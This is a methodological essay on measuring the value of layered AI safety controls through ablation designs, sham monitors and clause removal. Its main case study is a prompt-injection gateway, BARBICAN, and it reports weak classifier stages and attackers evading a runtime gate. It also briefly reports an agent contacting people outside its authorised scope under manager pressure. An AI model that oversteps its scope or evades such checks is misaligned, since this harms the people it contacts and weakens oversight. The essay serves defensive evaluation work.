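The best way to group controls depends on the decision the team is making. Grouping by stage, with input filters in one block and output checks in another, shows what would happen if the team stopped checking at that stage. This is useful when a whole stage adds delay or cost. But one stage may contain controls against several threats, and a later stage may catch what an earlier one lets through, so a low score for a block doesn't mean its controls are weak.

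Grouping controls by threat shows how exposed the system would be to, say, prompt injection without its dedicated defences. But some controls address several threats. Permission limits help against both hijacked agents and honest mistakes, though in an experiment they can belong to only one block. If they are in the prompt-injection block, removing that block also raises the risk from honest mistakes.

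A third option is to group controls by mechanism. *SHE* (2026) divides an agent's safeguards into a system prompt, a memory of past safety experience, a bank of rules and a policy on tools. The first two are text that guides the model, while the other two can trigger an intervention such as blocking an action. Testing the two kinds separately shows how much safety depends on the model following the text.

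*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) made a similar comparison for attacks that try to make a model leak information. Each defence that relied on the model's own behavior eventually allowed a leak with a severity of at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. With several of these defences combined, the worst leak in 5,000 attacks had a severity of 0.10. An output filter alone allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Testing the defences only one at a time would have made those that relied on the model look nearly worthless, even though they greatly limited the damage as a block.

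Controls may also share a dependency. In MAS-Guard, the three local checks are different prompts to one model, Gemma 4. Switching off everything that runs on a shared model shows what would happen during an outage. It also gives a rough idea of the damage if an attacker fooled that model, though an attack might fool only some of the checks. Grouping by stage could put controls with the same weakness in different blocks, and the experiment would then never remove them all without also removing other controls.

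Controls that can replace one another belong in one block to test whether their shared function matters, and in different blocks to decide which of them to keep. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows why, using roles in a team of AI agents. Leave-one-out scores fall sharply when every agent has an identical copy, so the paper judges each role by the copies' combined credit.

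*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) tested four controls as a block on an agent that sends client updates for a simulated investment firm. The controls were a written purpose, limits on which records the agent can retrieve, a ledger that compares authorised with actual scope, and a check before each action. Without a stated purpose, and under pressure from a manager to reach more people, the agent contacted people outside the authorised group in 13 of 15 runs. With all four controls, it never did so, which is good evidence that the block matters.

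Voroshilov then removed the controls one at a time and concluded that each is sufficient by itself. That is hard to believe of the ledger, which Voroshilov says changes no behavior. To find out which control to keep, a team has to run each one alone, not just remove it from the full set.

### Sequential bifurcation

The two-stage plan above is an example of group screening. During the Second World War, the US army considered saving effort by pooling soldiers' blood samples to test for syphilis, since a negative result would clear everyone in the pool. Statisticians later applied the same logic to experiments and called it group screening.

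Sequential bifurcation is a version that chooses each run in light of earlier results. The team puts the controls in a list, compares all of them with none, and then keeps splitting any group that makes a difference. Suppose that, of the 24 controls, only numbers 15 and 22 do anything, and that they remove 10 and 6 points of risk:

| Run | Controls on | Risk | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 20% | |
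| 2 | 1–24 | 4% | together they remove 16 points |
| 3 | 1–12 | 20% | 1–12 do nothing |
| 4 | 1–18 | 10% | 13–18 remove 10 points, 19–24 remove 6 |
| 5 | 1–15 | 10% | 13–15 remove 10, 16–18 do nothing |
| 6 | 1–14 | 20% | 15 removes 10 |
| 7 | 1–21 | 10% | 19–21 do nothing, 22–24 remove 6 |
| 8 | 1–22 | 4% | 22 removes 6 |

Eight runs are enough to find both. *Finding the Important Factors in Large Discrete-Event Simulation* (Kleijnen, Bettonvil and Persson, 2003) applied the method to a simulated supply chain at the telecoms company Ericsson, with 92 inputs such as transport speed and product demand. Average weekly cost was 4.0 million with every input set low and 34.0 million with every input set high. It was 9.3 million with only the 79 inputs that Ericsson could control set high, so the other 13 accounted for most of the rise. The method produced a shortlist of 11 inputs after 21 combinations,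 each repeated five times.

The savings depend on the controls' effects adding up, and the effects of redundant controls don't. Suppose instead that controls 15 and 22 are substitutes, and either one cuts risk from 20% to 4%. Turning on controls 1–18 now brings risk down to 4%, so adding 19–24 seems to do nothing and the team dismisses control 22. If the list had run in the opposite order, the team would have dismissed control 15.

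Kleijnen and colleagues correct for interactions between pairs by adding a mirror run to each run, with every setting reversed. The mirror of run 4 has only controls 19–24 on and also gives a risk of 4%. Averaging over both directions attributes 8 points each to 13–18 and 19–24, so both groups stay in the search. This doubles the number of runs. Even mirror runs can miss a control that helps in some combinations and hurts in others, if its average effect is zero. The method therefore also assumes that a control with no average effect has no interactions.

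Kleijnen and colleagues checked the shortlist on a newer version of the Ericsson simulation by changing all the dismissed inputs together, and found no significant effect. The equivalent check for a set of safety controls is to turn off all the dismissed controls together and leave the shortlisted ones on. This takes one extra run and can catch dismissed controls that compensate for each other's absence.

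The method also assumes that effects within a group do not cancel. Sanchez, Wan and Lucas (2005), in *A Two-Phase Screening Procedure for Simulation Experiments*, tested this assumption on invented systems with 7 to 511 factors. When all the effects had the same sign, a refined form of sequential bifurcation found nearly all the largest ones. When about a quarter had the opposite sign, it found around 88% of the largest effects. When half did, it found none of them in 5,800 trials. The first test compared all factors on with all factors off, and there was almost no difference, so the search ended after about 11 runs.

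To fix this, they first estimated the direction of each effect with a small fractional factorial, then searched the positive and negative effects separately. This found almost all of the largest effects in every case. But with 127 factors, it took more than 3,000 runs on average, because the results were noisy and about 60% of the factors mattered. Group screening saves the most runs when few controls have any effect.

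Safety controls can easily have opposite effects on risk. The slower stage of Anthropic's action classifier is meant to release harmless actions but also releases some harmful ones. If a team tested it in a block with a control that removes as much risk as it adds, they would see no change and might dismiss both. It is safer to write down each control's expected effect on each harm before forming blocks, and to keep controls that reduce false alarms separate. The expected direction may still be wrong. In *NRT-Bench*, switching on the whole set of guardrail layers lowered attack success on one model and raised it on another.

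### Fractional factorials and aliasing

A fractional factorial tests a chosen subset of the combinations, and the missing runs make some effects impossible to tell apart, or "aliased". This can be badly misleading. Suppose we add a control C that does nothing to the earlier example of redundant controls A and B, where the risk is 20% when both are off and 4% otherwise.

| Even number of controls on | Risk | Odd number of controls on | Risk |
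|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20% | C | 20% |
| A + C | 4% | A | 4% |
| B + C | 4% | B | 4% |
| A + B | 4% | A + B + C | 4% |

Suppose a team runs only the even half. Average risk is 4% with C on and (20 + 4) / 2 = 12% with C off. The team would credit C with an 8-point reduction that C did not cause, the same reduction it would credit to A and B. If the team runs only the odd half, average risk is 12% with C on and 4% with C off, so C appears to cause an 8-point increase.

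In the even half, C is on only when exactly one of A and B is on. Comparing C on with C off therefore also compares having one of the redundant pair on with having both or neither on. As a result, the estimated effect of C equals its true effect minus half the interaction between A and B. The true effect is 0 and the interaction is −16 points, so the estimate is +8 points. In the odd half, half the interaction is added instead, and the estimate is −8 points. Repeating the same four runs would reduce the random error in the estimate but wouldn't remove this bias.

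A few follow-up runs can separate the effects. After the even half, a team can run A + B + C and compare it with A + B. Both give 4%, so C adds nothing to A + B. C alone and no controls both give 20%, so C does nothing by itself either. After the odd half, the team can add runs with A + B and with no controls. Running all four missing combinations completes the full factorial, where C's two false scores average to zero.

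Larger designs can separate the most important effects. Woods and Lewis classify designs by resolution. In a resolution III design, at least one main effect is aliased with a two-factor interaction, as in the example above. Resolution IV separates main effects from two-factor interactions but leaves some of those interactions aliased with each other. Resolution V separates all main effects and two-factor interactions from one another. The 32-run half fraction for six blocks goes further, mixing each block's main effect only with the interaction among the other five.

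Statisticians often ignore interactions among many factors. Woods and Lewis report substantial evidence from physical experiments that main effects and two-factor interactions usually matter more. That principle fails for redundant controls. Suppose any one of six blocks is enough to cut risk from 20% to 4%. Of the 64 possible runs, only the one with all six blocks off gives 20%. If a team tests only the half with an odd number of blocks on, it misses that run, so all 32 results are 4% and no block appears to have any effect. A team that suspects redundancy should make sure the runs it tests include the one with no controls.

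*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) used a resolution V half fraction to study five ingredients of small language models. It trained 16 of the 32 combinations twice each, and warns that a small estimate could hide two large contributions with opposite signs. Separating the effects doesn't guarantee good estimates of them. In Liu's study of agent components, adding the ten pairwise interactions to the statistical model reduced the share of variation it explained in held-out combinations from 87% to 75%.

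*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) used a resolution IV design on four components of a coding agent. It tested 8 of the 16 combinations, then a ninth that the main effects predicted would be best. Two of the components relied on the same checking program, so the main effect of one partly reflected the other, and no choice of combinations could fix this.

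Health researchers have developed the multiphase optimization strategy, a procedure built around such designs, for treatments with several parts. *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST) to optimize an HIV care continuum* planned a fractional factorial experiment on five components, including counselling, peer mentorship and support groups. It needed 512 participants, compared with 2,560 for five separate experiments.

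*Integrating implementation science and intervention optimization* explains that researchers using the strategy may drop any component because of its performance or cost. They then evaluate the chosen package as a whole. AI developers could usefully do the same, because a fractional experiment may never have tested the stack they choose. The accuracy of that stack's predicted risk would then depend on the interactions they decided to ignore.

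### The Owen value

A team that has grouped controls into blocks may want to divide credit among the blocks, then among the controls in each. For the first step, it can compute Shapley values, treating each block as one player. For MAS-Guard, this attributes roughly 18 points of the 22.3-point fall in attack success to the local block, 4 to the semantic block and 0.3 to the deterministic block.

The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, goes on to divide each block's credit among its members. Imagine installing the controls one at a time, as for the Shapley value, but finishing each block before starting the next. The blocks can go in in any order, and so can the controls within a block. A control's Owen value is its average marginal contribution over all such orders:

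Ow(i) = Σ w(|T|, m) × w(|S|, b) × Δ(i, T ∪ S), where w(s, n) = s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!

Here m is the number of blocks and b is the number of controls in i's block. The sum runs over every selection T of the other blocks and every selection S of the other controls in i's block. |T| is the number of blocks in T, and T ∪ S means that every control in T's blocks and every control in S is on.

Grouping controls into blocks solves one problem with copies, which is that adding one can lower another control's credit. Suppose a monitor and a filter are substitutes, so either one alone removes the same 16 points of risk as both together. Each has a Shapley value of 8 points. If the team adds an exact copy of the filter, all three controls get about 5.3 points, so the monitor loses credit even though it performs the same. With both filters in one block, the Owen value gives the monitor 8 points and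 each filter 4.

*Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) lists five conditions that only the Owen value satisfies. Four resemble those for the Shapley value, except that the rule giving interchangeable controls equal credit now applies within a block. The fifth requires equal credit for blocks that contribute equally. Because of this fifth condition, moving a control to another block can change its score even if its behavior stays the same. *Shapley Sets* (2023) finds groups from how the measured function splits into separate parts, so they don't have to be chosen in advance. To use this method on a safety stack, a team would first have to measure enough combinations of controls to see how the risk splits.

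Owen values need far fewer runs than Shapley values, because at most one block is partly on in any run. For 24 controls in six blocks of four, there are 64 combinations of whole blocks and 6 × 14 × 32 = 2,688 in which one block is partly on, for a total of 2,752 runs. Shapley values would need 16,777,216. The two-stage plan takes at most 96 runs, which is too few to calculate Owen values for individual controls, because it tests the controls inside only two blocks and always leaves the rest of the stack on when it does.

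## What does it mean to switch a control off?

The designs above treat each control as a switch and R(N ∖ {i}), the risk with control i off, as a single number. It is a single number, for example, when two filters both read every web page and either can reject it, because the other filter still reads every page when one is off. But some controls are routed stages, which receive only the inputs that an earlier control forwards to them.

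When a team switches off a routed stage, the stack can fail open, which lets the stage's inputs through, or fail closed, which blocks them. It can also use a fallback, such as a simpler rule. Suppose the coding agent's fast monitor forwards 100 suspicious commands to a slower one, and 90 of them are harmful. The fallback blocks any command that the fast monitor scored as highly suspicious.

| Slow monitor | Harmful commands let through | Harmless commands blocked | Leave-one-out score |
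|---|---|---|---|
| on | 4 | 2 | |
| off, fail open | 90 | 0 | +86 |
| off, fail closed | 0 | 10 | −4 |
| off, fallback | 15 | 3 | +11 |

The slow monitor could be the most valuable control in the stack or a slight liability, depending on what the test does with the inputs it would have checked, regardless of how well it works. That choice should match what the company would do without the monitor. For example, *Spider-Sense* (2026) is a defence for AI agents that combines a quick similarity check with a slower analysis. Removing the quick check largely preserved safety but made the system much less efficient, which is what we would expect if every input then went to the slow analysis. If the inputs had skipped both stages, the quick check would have looked essential to safety.

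Planned removals and breakdowns may also call for different choices. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a gate that authorises the actions of robots controlled by language models. If the gate hits an error, it rejects ordinary actions, though designers can authorise a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping or asking a human for help. The paper warns against letting the robot carry out the model's raw command when the gate has crashed. A fail-open ablation of this gate would show what happens if the robot is shipped without it, but not what happens when the gate crashes in a correctly built system.

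### One gateway, several answers

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion, Substitution, Repair and Transplant*, measured how much the choice matters on BARBICAN, a gateway their own research group built. BARBICAN checks requests between a language model and the outside tools it calls. Its design has four tiers. Fixed rules check for known attack patterns, a semantic layer compares the text with stored examples, and a calibration stage sets the thresholds for review and blocking. The last tier, the arbitrator, is a small neural classifier for inputs whose scores fall between the two thresholds. The gateway normally blocks any input that is still unresolved after that.

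The benchmark has 25,000 prompts, half of them malicious. In the reference run, BARBICAN blocked 10,084 of the 12,500 malicious prompts (80.7%) and 520 of the 12,500 harmless ones (4.2%). Two repeats on the same machine gave identical decisions, so even a difference of a few decisions between configurations is unlikely to be noise.

The arbitrator received 7,453 of the prompts, which the paper calls its band. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş switched the arbitrator off and let the band fail open, 674 decisions changed. The gateway missed 673 more attacks and stopped blocking one harmless prompt. A standard ablation table would credit the arbitrator with those 673 detections. But under the other two readings of deletion, only 135 and 12 decisions changed. With the arbitrator on, the gateway already blocks all but 12 prompts in the band, so any deletion that leads it to block the whole band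 should change 12 decisions.

The fail-open figure also depends on a control missing from the design documents. Failing open changed the whole band from "review" to "allow", but a later step can still block allowed requests with warning signs from earlier tiers. That step blocked 6,767 of the 7,453 requests and let 686 through. Without it, the arbitrator would have appeared to add several thousand detections.

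The result also depends on how decisions are scored. BARBICAN labels those 686 prompts "allow_limited" but lets them go ahead without restriction. If a company held such requests back and counted them as blocked, the same fail-open deletion would change no decisions.

### Fixing the verdict

Deleting the arbitrator removes its verdicts, the rule that selects its inputs, and the rule for cases it leaves unresolved. To separate these, the study distinguishes four operations that researchers often call "ablation".

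| Operation | What the team changes | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| deletion | switches the stage off and sends its inputs elsewhere | the stage, its routing and the rules that depend on it |
| constant substitution | leaves the stage in place but fixes its verdict | the influence of its verdicts |
| repair | corrects a fault in the stage | whether the system improves when the stage does |
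| transplant | puts another component, already tested elsewhere, in its place | whether the system would benefit from a better component |

Here are the results for the arbitrator:

| Run | Decisions changed | Attacks blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| reference run | | 10,084 | 520 |
| deletion, fail open | 674 | 9,411 | 519 |
| verdict fixed at "malicious" | 12 | 10,096 | 520 |
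| verdict fixed at "benign" | 140 | 9,944 | 520 |
| repair | 55 | 10,043 | 520 |
| transplant | 16 | 10,092 | 520 |

The two constants bound the effect that the arbitrator's verdicts can have. With every verdict fixed at "malicious", BARBICAN blocks the entire band. With every verdict fixed at "benign", it still blocks 7,301 of the 7,453 prompts, because a "benign" verdict must meet further conditions before it can release a prompt. The other 152 go through, including the 12 that went through in the reference run.

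The verdict therefore makes no difference for the 7,301 prompts. Whatever verdicts a classifier gives, it can change the outcome for at most 152 prompts, or 0.6% of the benchmark. This limit, called the release bound, assumes that the verdict on one prompt doesn't affect the treatment of another. BARBICAN does have a rule that treats users more strictly after many refusals, but it never fired in these runs.

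All 152 prompts are attacks. The table shows that changing the fixed verdict from "malicious" to "benign" reduces the number of attacks blocked by 152 and leaves the number of harmless prompts blocked at 520. Every "benign" verdict that takes effect is therefore a mistake, and even a perfect classifier in the arbitrator's place could only match a line of code that always answers "malicious". The real arbitrator missed 12 more attacks than that line of code. Fixing the verdict at "malicious" also cut the average time per request from 89.8 to 34.5 milliseconds.

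Researchers who study the insides of neural networks have met a similar problem. They measure a component's importance by disabling it, often by setting its output to zero, but a zero may be an input that the rest of the network has never had to handle. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed replacing the output with whichever constant does the least damage. On standard tasks, this can reduce a component's apparent importance to a small fraction of what setting it to zero suggests. The same idea works for a control:

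V(i) = min over k of R(i fixed at k) − R(N)

V(i) is how much worse the system gets when the best constant replaces the control's verdicts. With risk measured as the number of missed attacks, the best constant for BARBICAN's arbitrator is "malicious", and V = 2,404 − 2,416 = −12. A team should also count false alarms, because "always block" is otherwise the best constant for almost any control. Counting them doesn't change the choice here, since both constants give the same number of false alarms.

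### Why a better classifier did not help

The arbitrator had been broken throughout the original evaluation, but the fault was not visible in any of the gateway's overall figures. A wrong setting in the arbitrator's tokenizer, which splits text into units for the model, filled the text with markers for unknown words. A classifier's AUC is the chance that it scores a random malicious input higher than a random harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the broken arbitrator's AUC on the benchmark was 0.392.

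Correcting the setting raised the AUC to 0.855, but the gateway then caught 41 fewer attacks. The repaired classifier's "benign" verdicts rose from 1,342 to 2,747, and about 93% of them were wrong, mainly because 96.8% of the band was malicious, compared with 30.1% of the prompts outside it. The earlier tiers had already separated out most of the benign prompts. The classifier's "benign" verdicts therefore released some attacks but no benign prompts.

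A repaired classifier might still be too weak to show what a good one could do, so Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş replaced it with a stronger public classifier, Prompt Guard 2. Its AUC on the band was 0.916, compared with 0.368 for the original. It correctly classified 202 of the band's 237 harmless prompts, but the gateway still blocked all 202. Only 16 decisions changed. The gateway caught 12 more attacks and missed four that it had caught before.

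They then put the same classifier into the semantic layer and left the original arbitrator in place. This changed 1,015 decisions, improving 577 and worsening 438. Detection rose from 80.7% to 81.3%, and the share of harmless prompts blocked fell from 4.2% to 3.7%. The semantic layer's scores help decide which prompts the gateway allows, blocks or sends for review, so a better classifier can affect far more outcomes in that layer than as the arbitrator. A team that tested Prompt Guard 2 only as an arbitrator might have concluded that it was no better than what they had.

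The release bound also holds only while the rest of the stack stays the same. After putting Prompt Guard 2 in the semantic layer, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also replaced the arbitrator with it. This second change altered 777 decisions, 724 of them for the worse. The arbitrator's verdicts had hardly mattered before because the gate they had to pass almost always stayed shut, but the new semantic scores opened it and 735 "benign" verdicts passed through. A team that drops or simplifies a stage because its bound is small should therefore measure the bound again after changing anything upstream.

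BARBICAN's benchmark is easy in some respects, which limits what its detection rates can show. The project's own text generator produced 20,519 of the 25,000 prompts, and a simple model that uses only the first word of each prompt classifies 96.7% of them correctly. On an independent set of 900 attacks and 1,103 harmless texts, the gateway caught 31.2% of the attacks and blocked 18.0% of the harmless texts. Prompt Guard 2 alone caught 78.2% and blocked 16.9%.

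The arbitrator also lacked influence on the independent set, so the synthetic prompts don't fully explain the result. Only 43.7% of that set's band was malicious, which left plenty of harmless texts for a good classifier to clear. Prompt Guard 2, as arbitrator, labelled 114 of them benign, but the gateway still blocked all 114. The conditions on release were enough to keep the arbitrator from helping there, while on the benchmark the skewed band also contributed.

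All of these results come from a gateway that the researchers' group built, which gave them access to the code and records they needed. They published the results even though they reflect badly on their own system. But one gateway can't show how common the problem is. An earlier gateway from the same group had a similar imbalance. Its review band was 92.9% malicious, and its review model was no more accurate than giving the same verdict every time. Both gateways may reflect design habits that other developers don't share.

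### When a stage's verdicts matter

A routed stage can be well worth having when the inputs sent to it are more evenly split between harmful and harmless, and the stack acts on both of its verdicts. Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 inputs and correctly identifies 90% of the harmful ones and 90% of the harmless ones.

| Band | Errors with the classifier | Errors if always "malicious" | Errors if always "benign" |
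|---|---|---|---|
| 500 harmful, 500 harmless | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| 970 harmful, 30 harmless | 100 | 30 | 970 |

In the balanced band, the classifier makes 400 fewer errors than either constant. In the skewed band, the same classifier makes 70 more errors than the constant "malicious". If p is the harmful share of a band of size |B|, m is the classifier's miss rate and s is the share of harmless inputs it clears, its advantage over always answering "malicious" is:

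|B| × [(1 − p) × s − p × m]

This counts a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad. At BARBICAN's p of 0.968, a classifier that clears 90% of harmless inputs needs a miss rate below 3% to match the constant, assuming the gateway acts on its verdicts. If missed attacks are worse than false alarms, the miss rate has to be even lower.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found the more favourable pattern in a cascade of public classifiers with a balanced band. The later stage was worth including, and deletion and substitution gave roughly the same estimate of its value. Both methods replaced useful decisions with much cruder ones, so the choice between them mattered less.

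An undocumented step in BARBICAN blocks some allowed requests. It receives 15,605 requests, of which 22.8% are malicious. It blocks 1,221 of them, including 1,146 attacks. Switching the step off loses those 1,146 detections, more than the gateway loses from a fail-open deletion of the arbitrator. Fixing the step's answer at "don't block" gives the same result, because the requests go ahead in both cases. Fixing it at "block" would catch nearly every attack but would also block every harmless prompt.

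Most of this step's value comes from which requests it blocks, rather than how many. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş calculated that it would catch about 278 attacks if it blocked 1,221 of its requests at random.

Constant substitution can also disturb the rest of the stack. In a live run of the "block" version, the string of refusals triggered the rule that treats users more strictly, because the benchmark sends every prompt as if from one user. That rule lowered the thresholds for review and blocking, which doubled the arbitrator's band to 14,944 prompts. In all, 13,934 decisions changed. Calculating the result from the saved records would have missed these side effects. A live run is therefore better for predicting what a change would do in service, although the calculation better measures the step's own verdicts.

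Some stacks avoid the difficulty because they don't route inputs. The study also tested NeMo Guardrails, a public guardrail toolkit, set up to flag an input if either of two checks did. On the independent set, a random forest classifier alone caught 70.3% of the attacks, a check on the length and predictability of the text alone caught 38.7%, and the two together caught 94.9%. There was no band of inputs to redirect, so deleting a check was the same as fixing its verdict at "benign", and it left exactly the other check's result. The leave-one-out scores are therefore 56.2 points for the classifier and 24.6 for the text check.

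### Sham controls

Making a control always return the same verdict can still change more than its decisions if people or AI systems can tell that the control is there. For example, an agent that reads "a monitor will check this command" may act more cautiously. A sham control looks active but does nothing. A sham monitor would show the same notices and take the same time as the real one, but let every command through.

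Comparing outcomes with no monitor, the sham and the real monitor separates the effect of the monitor's presence from the effect of its decisions. If 20% of sessions end in harm without a monitor, 14% with a sham and 5% with the real one, the monitor's presence accounts for 6 points of the reduction and its decisions for the other 9. A team could then ask whether replacing the monitor with a simple notice would keep some of the benefit, though an agent might learn that nothing gets blocked. This test belongs in a sandbox, where the harm isn't real.

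*Factorial Ablation for Causal Isolation of Runtime Alignment Mechanisms in Autonomous AI* added a sham to a factorial experiment on a "normative gate", a safety component that acts while the system is running. The original design crossed three types of gate with two other factors that had two settings each, so adding the sham gate raised the number of conditions from 12 to 16. Across 11,700 trials, the study found that the gate was the dominant factor, with a partial η² of 0.924, meaning that it explained 92.4% of the variation left after setting aside what the other factors explained.

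A large value shows that results differed greatly between types of gate, but not which types differed. If having any gate at all changed the system's behavior, the value could be large even with no difference between the real gate and the sham. Isolating the effect of the gate's decisions requires comparing the real gate with the sham. Human attackers in the study also evaded the mechanism 51.3% of the time, so a gate can have a large effect on an experiment's results and still provide weak protection.

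A good sham must match the original in everything except the part under test, which can be difficult. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) faced this problem with a model trained to play users who reveal personal facts only under certain conditions. Every training example included labels stating the conditions for each fact. Deleting the labels would give the model a kind of prompt it had never seen, so any drop in performance could come from the unfamiliar format.

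The study's placebo kept all the labels in place and shuffled the facts among them, which left the prompt's length unchanged. An alternative that swapped labels between characters was no good as a placebo, because 66.3% of the facts kept their true conditions. Even the chosen version had a flaw. An intimate fear could end up with a label meant for small talk, and a capable model might notice. (Written rules need their own kind of placebo, and *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (2026) recommends neutral text of the same length.)

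A team can also change how much power a control has without removing it. The safety adviser in *NRT-Bench* has four settings: no adviser, advice only, a veto that the operator can override with a documented reason, and a final veto. Comparing the first two settings measures the effect of the advice, and comparing advice only with the final veto measures what the power to block adds. A team that compared only the final veto with no adviser couldn't tell whether the veto was needed or the operator would have followed the advice anyway.

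### What an ablation should report

Few papers on layered defences give enough information to make these distinctions. *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, a version of the BARBICAN study, surveys 19 defences. Only one came with a statement of what happened to the inputs when a stage was deleted, and none came with a test that held a stage's verdict constant.

The exception was *ADR* (2026), a system that detects attacks on companies' AI agents. Its first stage, triage, clears plainly harmless sessions and passes the rest to a reasoning agent. In the ablation without triage, every event goes straight to the reasoning agent. From this description, a reader can tell that the experiment measures what triage saves and what errors it prevents or causes, not what would happen if nobody checked the events. Removing triage raised cost and delay and introduced false alarms.

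Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş argue that an ablation figure for a routed stage should come with three further pieces of information:

- what the system does with the stage's inputs after deletion, including how it enforces any in-between outcome such as "allow_limited"
- the harmful share of the inputs that normally reach the stage
- the results with the stage's verdict fixed, alongside the results of deletion

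Both checks take little extra work. Finding the harmful share of the inputs that reach a stage requires only the benchmark's existing labels and a record of which inputs reached it. Testing each constant verdict in place of the stage takes one more run. The harmful share alone isn't enough to judge a stage. The independent test of BARBICAN showed that a stage's verdicts may have no effect on the stack's output even when the inputs that reach it are balanced between harmful and harmless.

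A list of the controls that affect decisions would also help. BARBICAN's documents describe its calibration stage as adaptive, and removing it reduced detections by 815. But in the reference run it only switched between two fixed review thresholds, so the experiment measured the value of those thresholds, not of adaptation. Removing the step that blocks allowed requests reduced detections even more, but the design didn't name that step, so an ablation of the four documented tiers would never have tested it separately.

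The researchers also wrote an automated check before they ran the experiments. It looks for missing records, confirms that the reference run matches the earlier results, and tests whether any run's verdicts or timings are copies of the reference run's. This catches incomplete runs and interventions that never took place. It couldn't catch the tokenizer fault, because the earlier results contained the same fault and the reference run matched them.

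A team could also automatically rerun the stack after every change with each routed stage's verdict forced to "malicious" and then to "benign". On BARBICAN, that test would have shown how little the arbitrator's verdicts mattered. It would still have missed the broken tokenizer, because repairing it didn't change the results with the verdict forced to "malicious" and changed them by only one detection with "benign". To find that fault, the team would have had to score the arbitrator on its own, where an AUC below 0.5 would have been hard to overlook.

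## How are written rules and training stages ablated?

To ablate a written rule, a team has to edit the text that contains it, and to ablate a stage of safety training, it has to train the model again without that stage. These steps are necessary because a rule is part of a longer text and the effects of training are spread through the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. A classifier in a gateway, by contrast, can be switched off, although people disagree about what "off" should mean.

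### Removing a clause

Removing a clause from an agent's instructions can affect its behavior in ways that have nothing to do with the rule in that clause. Suppose a coding agent's instructions have 20 clauses, and clause 7 forbids deleting other people's work. Cutting clause 7 also shortens the instructions and moves clauses 8 to 20 closer to the top. If clause 7 was in capitals, the clauses around it may now get more of the model's attention. If clause 12 begins "The same ban applies to shared folders", "the same ban" now refers to nothing. *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) cites earlier work in which language models were sensitive to the order of examples, and formatting choices alone made results vary by up to 76%.

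Clauses can also conflict. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote over 300,000 queries that force a trade-off between principles in model specifications, which are developers' descriptions of how a model should behave. They found thousands of contradictions and ambiguities. If one clause tells the agent to finish every task and another tells it to stop when in doubt, removing the first changes how the agent applies the second, so the result depends on both clauses.

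For these reasons, removing clauses in blocks often makes sense. A block could contain a rule, its exceptions, any repetition of it, and the clauses that refer to it. For the deletion rule, the block would contain clause 7, clause 12 and perhaps a line in the closing summary.

Blocks take care of most cross-references, but removing one still changes the length and layout of the instructions. Other edits can separate those effects from the effect of the rule:

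| Edit | What it tests |
|---|---|
| delete the block | the rule, together with length, position and emphasis |
| replace it with neutral text of equal length | the rule's content, with the other clauses in place |
| reword it without changing its meaning | sensitivity to wording |
| shuffle the order of the clauses | sensitivity to position |

The neutral text should have the same format as the rule but be unrelated to the harm being tested. For the coding agent, it could describe how the company names its folders. Rewording the rule also shows how large a change in the harm rate must be before it can be attributed to deleting the rule. If five wordings of the same rule give harm rates between 3% and 8%, a rise from 5% to 7% after deletion could be due to wording alone.

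### Hardship stories and inadmissible evidence

Chun and Elkins removed rules in a two-by-two experiment. Eight models decided grade appeals, loan applications and emergency triage cases under fixed criteria, such as a minimum credit score of 680. Some files included an emotional story, which was inadmissible under the rules. Others included neutral text of about the same length, on a subject such as a botanical garden. They measured the approval rate with the emotional story minus the rate with the neutral text.

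The experiment varied whether the instructions included the inadmissibility rules and whether the story stood in its own labelled section or among the facts of the case. It produced 10,473 valid responses.

| Inadmissibility rules | Place of the story | Shift in approvals (95% interval) | Failures to follow the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | separate | −0.8 points (−4.3 to +2.6) | 5.5% |
| present | among the facts | +1.1 (−2.5 to +4.8) | 7.8% |
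| removed | separate | −0.3 (−3.8 to +3.1) | 10.6% |
| removed | among the facts | +2.4 (−1.1 to +5.8) | 12.4% |

Removing the rules shifted outcomes by 0.9 points on average, and moving the story into the facts shifted them by 2.3 points. Chun and Elkins call both effects negligible because they treat anything within 3 points as practically zero. But the intervals in the table imply a margin of error of about 3.5 points on each average, so the experiment found no clear effect of the rules but can't rule out an effect of 4 points.

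The rules had a more visible effect on the failure rates in the last column. Removing them nearly doubled the failure rate when the story was separate and raised it by more than half when the story was among the facts. The four rates average 9.1%, matching the share of the 11,520 attempts that gave no valid response, so the approval figures probably exclude these failures. Chun and Elkins attribute such failures to trouble with the answer format. A broken cross-reference may have contributed, because models still had to list the inadmissible facts they had ignored, even though the rules defining "inadmissible" had been removed. Replacing the rules with neutral text would not have restored that definition.

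### When removing a rule changes nothing

A null result like this one has at least three explanations, and they have different consequences for a team that wants a shorter prompt.

The model may have learned the rule in training, which would make the clause redundant for this model, but the clause could become necessary when the company switches to another one. Chun and Elkins also tested a model that had only been pretrained. It gave no valid output in 68.3% of cases, compared with 0.2% for instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow instructions. So the ability to follow the rules came from instruction tuning, although this doesn't show where the indifference to hardship stories came from.

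Another clause may still imply a rule that has been removed. When Chun and Elkins removed the rules, the conditions with a separate story apparently kept a label telling the model not to use the story for the decision. In another experiment, they kept the rules and softened or removed the label. The shifts were −0.4 points with the explicit label, −1.1 with a milder one and +1.0 with none. Most conditions in each experiment therefore kept some version of the prohibition. The condition that came closest to removing both the rules and the label, with no rules and the story placed among the facts, had the largest shift in either experiment.

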